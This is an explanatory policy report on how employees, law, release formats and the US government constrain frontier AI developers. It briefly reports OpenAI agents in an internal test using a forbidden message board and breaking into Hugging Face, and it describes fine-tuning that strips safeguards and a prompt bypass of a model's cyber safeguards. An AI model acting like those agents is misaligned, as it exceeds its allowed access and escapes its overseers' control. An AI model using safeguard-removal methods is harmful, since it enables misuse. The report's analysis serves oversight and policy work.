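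Support for the letter varied between companies. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Senior people were overrepresented among the signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. xAI was the most obvious absence.

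Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed the letter as companies. Their endorsements made it more useful to a government by showing that management as well as staff wanted such tools. They also make the letter weak evidence that staff can constrain their employers, because neither company had to give anything up. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, objected that the wording played down the danger. thezvi partly agrees but thinks the mild wording let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was.

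An earlier petition was a harder test because it asked employers to turn down business. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In "We Will Not Be Divided", nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon anyway, though it said the contract kept similar limits. Unlike the staff in 2023, the signatories had not threatened to leave together.

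### Who the law protects

Three laws, one of them only proposed, would protect staff who disclose a danger.

| Law | People | Disclosures | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, with the state's older whistleblower law | Employees; only some for dangers that break no law | Legal violations and catastrophic dangers | Contractors, outside evaluators, disclosures to the press |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Anyone with a work relationship governed by EU law | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Most staff in the United States; possibly risks from internal use |
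| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, failure to respond to serious dangers | Not in force |

Even before SB 53, California law protected any employee who reported a legal violation to the authorities. SB 53 created new duties for developers, so staff can now report, for example, that a large developer has misled the public about catastrophic risk or ignored its own safety framework.

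The law also protects "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, notes that this definition could cover anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

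The danger must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must arise from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI points out that an attack directed by a human does not qualify, however large.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how difficult this could be for an employee. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to warn California's attorney general in June 2026 that agents in a test were using a forbidden message board. The engineer might reasonably have feared an autonomous cyberattack, but for legal protection would have needed reasonable cause to believe either that it could cause harm on that scale or that OpenAI had broken the law. An early warning is useful because nobody yet knows how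 serious the problem is, but that uncertainty also weakens the legal protection.

Under SB 53, employees can make protected reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. The statute does not list journalists or the public. California's older law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but SB 53 adds no similar right to refuse dangerous work that is lawful.

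An employee who alleges retaliation must show that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. A court can also order temporary relief before trial, which matters to someone who has just lost a salary. The threat of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the official penalty, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 per violation for companies whose revenue may exceed $500 million.

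It is less certain that a protected report would lead to any action. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* adds that the attorney general's office must be able to understand and test technical claims, and has announced plans to hire an AI expert.

The European directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, explain that it protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers who go to the press keep that protection if an earlier report brought no adequate response, or if the danger to the public is imminent. National laws vary, so protection may be weaker in some countries than in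 others.

For frontier developers, the most important limit is that EU law must govern the work relationship. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract can still use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts anonymous reports from people professionally connected to a provider. The engineer would have the Commission's promise of confidentiality but no European protection against dismissal. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

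The proposed federal law would give American staff wider protection, with no threshold of 50 casualties. Six US senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and if the company retaliated, they could win back their job and receive twice their lost pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that have backed the bill, but PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* shows that it was still in committee in July 2026.

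### Replies to people who report

An employee who reports a problem internally also needs to know what happened to the report. Carlucci and colleagues' record of their composite developer lists an internal chat channel and an anonymous one for staff, but the entry for feedback reads "no return channel specified". Without a reply, the employee cannot tell whether colleagues have fixed the problem, are still investigating it or have ignored it, and so cannot judge whether to go to a regulator.

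The law partly fills this gap. Under SB 53, a large developer must give covered employees an anonymous channel and send each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. This duty does not cover messages in an ordinary chat channel. The European directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU's AI Office sets itself similar deadlines and also aims to tell whistleblowers within fourteen working days whether it can handle their case.

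SB 53 also requires developers to share the disclosures and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a disclosure accuses. This gives a board information that might otherwise reach only middle management. But quarterly updates may still arrive too late, since less than seven weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board at OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face.

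### Resignations and moves to rivals

Resigning lets employees stop contributing to work they consider dangerous, and many also explain publicly why they left. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future, more capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He said his team had struggled to get computing capacity and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. Eleven days after his criticism, OpenAI's board announced a Safety and Security Committee. The timing suggests the resignation had some influence, but OpenAI did not say so.

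Two resignations in early 2026 had less visible effect. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February with a public letter that warned of a world "in peril" but did not ask the company to reverse a specific decision. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the Pentagon agreement, which she said the company had announced before defining adequate limits. OpenAI kept the agreement. A general warning like Sharma's is easier to acknowledge and ignore than Leike's complaint about computing capacity, which directors could check.

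Leike joined Anthropic the same month. Such moves are easy in California, where employers generally can't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one. Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures predate much of the industry's recent growth, and they do not show whether people moved for safety, money or more interesting work.

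Departures like these give a developer a commercial reason to treat safety staff well, because losing them strengthens a competitor. But they probably do little to slow the industry, since the people who leave use their skills elsewhere in it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over safety, and it now competes with OpenAI. Skilled people also move for reasons unrelated to safety. Shengjia Zhao, for example, helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI before he became Meta's chief scientist.

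A single resignation usually does little more than move skill to another developer, unless the person leaves the field or takes a specific complaint to someone who can act on it. A threat by most of the staff to leave at once is a much stronger constraint, but they still need somewhere to go. When most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, they could go to Microsoft.

### Fewer people who could object

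Automated research could weaken all of these actions, because it leaves fewer people who could notice a problem and object. A smaller group is also easier to pressure or mislead, and can keep a secret more easily. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to the company's codebase.

Developers still employ many potential critics. The LinkedIn count used for the petition figures put Anthropic at more than 5,500 employees and OpenAI at more than 10,000. The number who understand a particular training run matters more, but companies do not publish it.

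Automation would also make strikes and mass resignations less effective. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because the company could hardly operate without its staff, but a developer whose agents could continue the research would have less reason to negotiate. Like employees, agents might refuse instructions or report problems, but they would not be an independent check on management, because the developer can retrain or replace any that object.

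## What a developer can still control after releasing a model

Directors, managers and employees can constrain a model most easily while the developer has the only copy. After a release, the developer's control depends on who holds the weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Developers release models in four main forms:

- a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers and answers requests that customers send
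- a hosted model that customers may fine-tune, which means training it further on their own examples
- weights placed with a cloud partner, which runs the model for its own customers
- open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter

| | Hosted | Hosted, with fine-tuning | Weights with a cloud partner | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch use | Yes | Yes | Only as far as the contract allows | No |
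| Ban a user | Yes | Yes | Through the partner | No |
| Patch | Yes | Yes, but each customer's version may need its own fix | Through the partner | Only by publishing a new version |
| Withdraw | Yes | Yes | Through the partner | No |
| Notify users | Yes | Yes | Often through the partner | Only by public notice |
| Feedback that returns | Usage records, complaints | The same, plus customers' training examples | What the partner passes on | Published research, news, voluntary reports |

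A developer has the most control over a hosted model because every request passes through its servers. It can use that control for reasons other than safety. OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor in November 2026 because it could not be sure that Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, would respect its contract, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). The withdrawal of hosted Anthropic models in June 2026 also depended on this kind of control.

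When customers fine-tune a hosted model, the developer still holds the weights. It can check the training examples customers upload and test the resulting versions. But it has many versions to monitor, and a fix to the original may not reach them.

A contract can require a cloud partner to cut off a dangerous user or delete its copy of the model, but the partner's staff have to do this, and they may be the only people who can identify the user. The developer usually has even less control over a copy on a customer's own machines. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI list supplying such a copy as a separate way of putting a model on the market.

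Developers who publish weights permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users, update safeguards or withdraw the model, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). They can release a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

### Why fine-tuning can remove safeguards

A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training on a large body of text, and developers usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests much later. This later training mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge, and leaves the knowledge in place. In 2023, Jain and colleagues compared the effect of fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around abilities that further training could quickly revive. The same year, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken safeguards even when the customer meant no harm.

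Researchers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove, with limited success. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The paper's own approach was to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). One was trained on all the text. For others, the researchers first removed documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the pre-training documents. A more selective version used a small classifier to choose which of those documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation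 used for training.

The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and performed as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as safeguards added late in training withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly defeated the late safeguards tested for comparison.

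A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied alongside the question, for example through a search tool. Adding a late safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. The models were far smaller than frontier models, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack. Filtering may be less suitable for cybersecurity, where much of the dangerous knowledge also makes a model a good programmer.

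Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a developer can influence an open model after release. However, the developer has to act before pre-training, so adding the protection to an existing model means training it again from scratch.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

A developer's last strong control over an open model is the decision to publish it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open models released that August, argues that testers should examine the versions of an open model that an attacker could create. Developers had more often reported how frequently the published version refused unsafe requests.

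*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the larger model. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. It then retrained the model in two ways. One reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming the model's other abilities. The other made the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

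The retrained model still performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that was below the company's High threshold in both fields. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran biology tests in which the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High.

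These tests set a good example for other developers because they examine what the model could become. But they estimated what an attacker could do in August 2025, and attackers can keep trying better methods for as long as copies exist. OpenAI also designed the tests, ran most of them and judged the results.

OpenAI also justified the release by arguing that the model added little to the danger from existing open models. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much danger OpenAI's added. That supports the decision to release this model. The argument is less reliable as a general rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next, and many small increases can add up to a large one.

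OpenAI also got less encouraging results from data filtering than O'Brien and colleagues did. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in pre-training, but the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Filtering may achieve little unless the developer removes nearly all of the dangerous material, although the two projects differed in too many ways to be sure.

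Tests of newer open models suggest that many attackers would not need to retrain them. In 2026, AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their safeguards barely hindered the tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and that it helped with offensive cyber operations without resistance.

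### How long restrictions on closed models matter

Developers of closed models keep the weights private, so they can monitor users and withhold dangerous features. These controls matter less once someone else publishes an equally capable open model. The time between the two releases therefore roughly indicates how long the controls are useful.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a combined score across many benchmarks to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. The average difference in score was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

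AISI looked only at cyber abilities. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February. In longer simulated attacks, it was comparable to one from November 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
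| AISI, open models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The 2026 estimates put the lag at about four to seven months and show no clear trend. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate grew slightly.

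The true lag between open and closed models may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers concentrate on public ones, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, AISI may have overstated the lag, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, notes that Epoch AI and CAISI both use simple test set-ups, without the coding tools that models learn to use in training.

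An open model can also be only a short time behind closed models but much less capable, if the closed models have just improved quickly. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Two of those, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were among the largest advances AISI had measured. AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon an open model will match them.

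Several months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix vulnerable software, but defenders may have less time for each flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A developer can't prevent such attacks by withholding similar abilities from its own customers, because the open model's users don't need the developer's permission.

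### Hosting platforms

Once weights are open, other parties have some of the control the developer gave up. A hosting platform can remove a model's page or restrict who downloads it. In 2022, for example, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model an independent developer had trained on abusive forum posts. Removing a page makes a model harder to find, but it does not affect copies people already have.

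Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives the price as $12.93 billion and says more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models. He promises that it will support models from every developer and will not require Nvidia's chips. He also expects Nvidia to help with safety and model evaluation, but he sets no rule for removing dangerous models.

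Buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia influence over how developers distribute open models. Nvidia earns money when people run models, so it may have little commercial reason to restrict popular ones. Stan (2026) explains in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia control an important distribution point. Answering this competition question would not settle who should decide when a model is too dangerous to host. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*, the purchase should close in the first half of 2027.

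Under European Commission guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's platform remains the model's provider, so the developer, not the platform, has the main legal duties.

| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Retires a hosted model | Customers' use of it | Usage records | Used |
| Hosting platform | Disables downloads | Future copies from that platform | User reports, public complaints | Used |
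| Downstream modifier | Adds or removes safeguards | Its own version of an open model | Its own tests | Used |
| Nobody | Recalls every copy | An open model | None | Missing |

### When a modifier becomes a provider

People who alter an open model can make it more dangerous than its developer intended. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they become the provider of the new version only if their changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the potential for large-scale harm). As a rough guide, a change meets this test if it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

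For example, Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's larger open model took 4.9 × 10²⁴ floating point operations, a computer's basic calculations. A third of that is about 1.6 × 10²⁴, so a company that used more than this to modify the model would normally become the provider of the modified version. The company's duties would cover only the modification, unless the original model was already in the systemic-risk category.

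If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. OpenAI's model is below the level at which European law presumes systemic risk, so the smaller fixed threshold would apply, which is almost 50 times lower than the normal one. How much a developer discloses can therefore change who has legal duties.

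The one-third rule does little about safeguard removal, which takes much less computation. Even the heaviest fine-tuning attack O'Brien and colleagues tried used less than 0.06% as much text as the original training, and ordinary safeguards can be removed with far less. Computation for a given model grows roughly with the amount of text, so the heaviest attack would have had to be about 600 times larger to reach one third of the original computation.

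The European Commission could still argue that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and mentions only the one-third threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

A high threshold has advantages, because most modifications are harmless and regulators could not supervise everyone who adapts a model. A better rule for this danger might apply to anyone who publishes a version with its safeguards deliberately removed, however little computation they used. The rule would be hard to enforce against anonymous publishers, but platforms could at least remove the versions they found.

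### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights argue that the developer's loss of control is partly a benefit. AISI notes that users can run an open model without sending data to its developer and adapt it to their needs. The developer can't later change the model or take it away. When OpenAI decided to end Cursor's access, Cursor's users had no such protection.

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations signed a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* reports that the letter argued that open weights increase competition and make businesses less dependent on a single supplier. The signatories accepted that developers have less control after release, but wanted targeted safeguards rather than broad restrictions. Many of them profit from open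 models, which is a reason to examine their claims carefully but not to dismiss them.

Open weights also allow more outside scrutiny. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI decided which dates METR's reviewers could examine, whereas anyone can test an open model without permission. Some safety research, including work at AISI, needs direct access to weights. But outsiders who find a flaw in an open model can't make its users install a correction. Open release improves feedback about the model but removes much of the developer's ability to respond. It reveals little about how the developer trained the model or what happened in internal tests.

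Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July intrusion, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because criminals can change their methods in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

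Both arguments are reasonable, and their relative weight depends on the model. The case for open release is strong when a model could do only modest harm at worst, since mistakes then do limited damage and the benefits are wide. The case weakens as the potential harm grows, because a developer that misjudges it can't undo the release.

### Stolen weights

Theft of a model is an unplanned release. The developer can still withdraw its own hosted version, but it cannot control the stolen copy and may not know it exists. Nobody will have tested the model as an open release, and the thief can fine-tune away safeguards the developer added late in training.

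A disadvantage of placing weights with partners is that each additional organisation holding a copy adds people and computers that the developer has to trust. Weights have leaked before. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove it, but copies kept circulating. In 2024, the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

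The European Commission requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the models and their physical infrastructure against theft. This protection matters more as closed models improve, because a thief would get the newest abilities without waiting for an open model to catch up. A developer could run worst-case tests like OpenAI's on models it never plans to publish, to learn how much harm a theft could cause.

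## What United States governments can order developers to do

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, so a government that can give the developer orders can take the model off the market. The US government did this in June 2026, when Anthropic shut off its two newest models for all customers worldwide within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department. Congress had not written a law for this purpose, so the department used an export law.

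Besides stopping a release, a government can demand information, inspect a model, order a change, punish a developer, and grant or refuse contracts. The table lists the main federal powers of each kind. It marks a power as unused if there is no public record of its use on a frontier developer.

| Control action | Legal basis | Body | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Federal Trade Commission Act; Congress's subpoena power | Federal Trade Commission (FTC); congressional committees | Court order, then contempt | Used |
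| Inspect a model before release | Executive Order 14409 | National Security Agency and other agencies | None | Voluntary |
| Order a change | Export Control Reform Act, by withholding a licence | Commerce Department | Fines, prison | Used |
| Stop a release | Export Control Reform Act | Commerce Department | Fines, prison | Used |
| Punish | Export Control Reform Act | Commerce and Justice Departments | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each crime | Held but unused |
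| Grant or refuse contracts | Procurement law | Defense Department and other buyers | Lost business | Used |

The federal government once had a more direct way to learn about training runs. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

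### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that blocked many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend important computer systems. Days before the release, Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable and approved it for launch, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

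The order and its withdrawal took three weeks:

- On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get round Fable's safeguards, according to Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House*.
- On 12 June, senior officials met in the morning and urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It had disabled both models by midnight, according to R Street, a think tank.
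- On 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials.
- On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at over 100 American companies and federal agencies.
- On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that evening.
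- On 1 July, Fable 5 returned to the public with an added safeguard.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

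Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted to block Fable for Americans too. That is plausible, because an official told Axios in *Scoop* that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied it with computing capacity, and tested its models. Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one instance Fable wrote code that exploited one. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to The Irish Times. Jassy then spoke to officials, though one person familiar with the talks told Cai and Haslett that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Others said he had raised concerns about frontier models in general.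 Amazon would not discuss what it told the government.

### The two accounts

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company's conduct had destroyed trust. Officials also told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the model's full cyber abilities.

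Anthropic says that the flaw was minor and that the government would not explain its concerns. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first called to ask Anthropic to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, without giving details. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

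The two sides also disagree about whether officials could reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. The source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The public evidence about the flaw favours Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists eight other models that could produce the same exploit, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic had also trained a classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report, and says it works in over 99% of cases. Commerce lifted the controls after that. Blocking one technique would hardly have been enough if the bypass had opened all of the model's cyber abilities.

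But Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic had also decided that the unrestricted model was too dangerous for general release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that easily bypassed safeguards would make Fable a reasonable target for government action. The officials therefore had a legitimate concern, even if this finding did not justify a worldwide shutdown.

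The fix, a new classifier, also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic sends those requests to an older model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints after the relaunch about blocked biology questions and restricted coding.

### How long each leg took

The dates make it possible to time the government's control loop, from the release to the return of the models.

| Leg | Start | End | Length |
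|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback reaches the White House | Release, 9 June | Jassy's warning, 11 June | 2 days |
| Officials decide | Jassy's warning | Letter, 12 June | 1 day |
| Anthropic complies | Letter, 5:21 p.m. | Midnight at the latest | Under 7 hours |
| Partial clearance | Letter | Mythos 5 partly restored, 26 June | 14 days |
| Full clearance | Letter | Controls lifted, 30 June | 18 days |
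| Fable returns | Controls lifted | 1 July | 1 day |

Fable was shut down three days after its release and stayed unavailable for about nineteen days. The shutdown came very quickly by government standards, and much faster than OpenAI's response to its own agents that summer.

Officials acted this quickly partly because they didn't wait for anyone to settle how serious the flaw was. That is sensible when a delay could cause great harm and the order itself does little damage. This order took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, told The Irish Times that it also stopped allied governments from using the models for cyber defence.

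The order may also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter of 26 June that lifted this requirement.

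The feedback also depended on luck. Government testers had examined Fable before its release, but the warning that led to the order came from Amazon, which happened to be testing it. Officials might not have heard the warning if Amazon had had a weaker relationship with the White House.

### Is access to a model an export?

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. The department can send one without first publishing a rule. It has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

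Export law also covers some transfers within the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law can treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Someone who receives a model's weights has clearly received technology, but it is much less clear whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has.

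Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether such access is an export. The user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In 2016 the department also said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

The government's best reply is that access to a model could transfer some of its technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not turn every conversation with a model into an export.

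The letter also went further than one of the rules it cited, which concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China. Lutnick restricted foreigners of every nationality. Another provision he cited allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits the case better but does not settle whether access is an export.

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible and suggests that some of the models' answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any type of answer. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had less reason to do so if existing law clearly covered remote access.

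A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The legal theory behind the order remains unsettled, but Anthropic faced criminal penalties and obeyed within hours, while a court challenge could take months. In the short term, an order with a doubtful legal basis can constrain a developer as effectively as a sound one.

### An executive order without a standard for blocking releases

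Ten days before the letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on testing frontier models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

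The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones qualify. The threshold determines which models the government would like to examine, but the order does not specify a test result that would make a model too dangerous to release.

The order's section on frontier models also cannot be used as a basis for mandatory licensing. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including export control, so Commerce could require a licence without breaking the order. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic that Fable would be the order's first test case. The agencies still had seven weeks left to design the framework.

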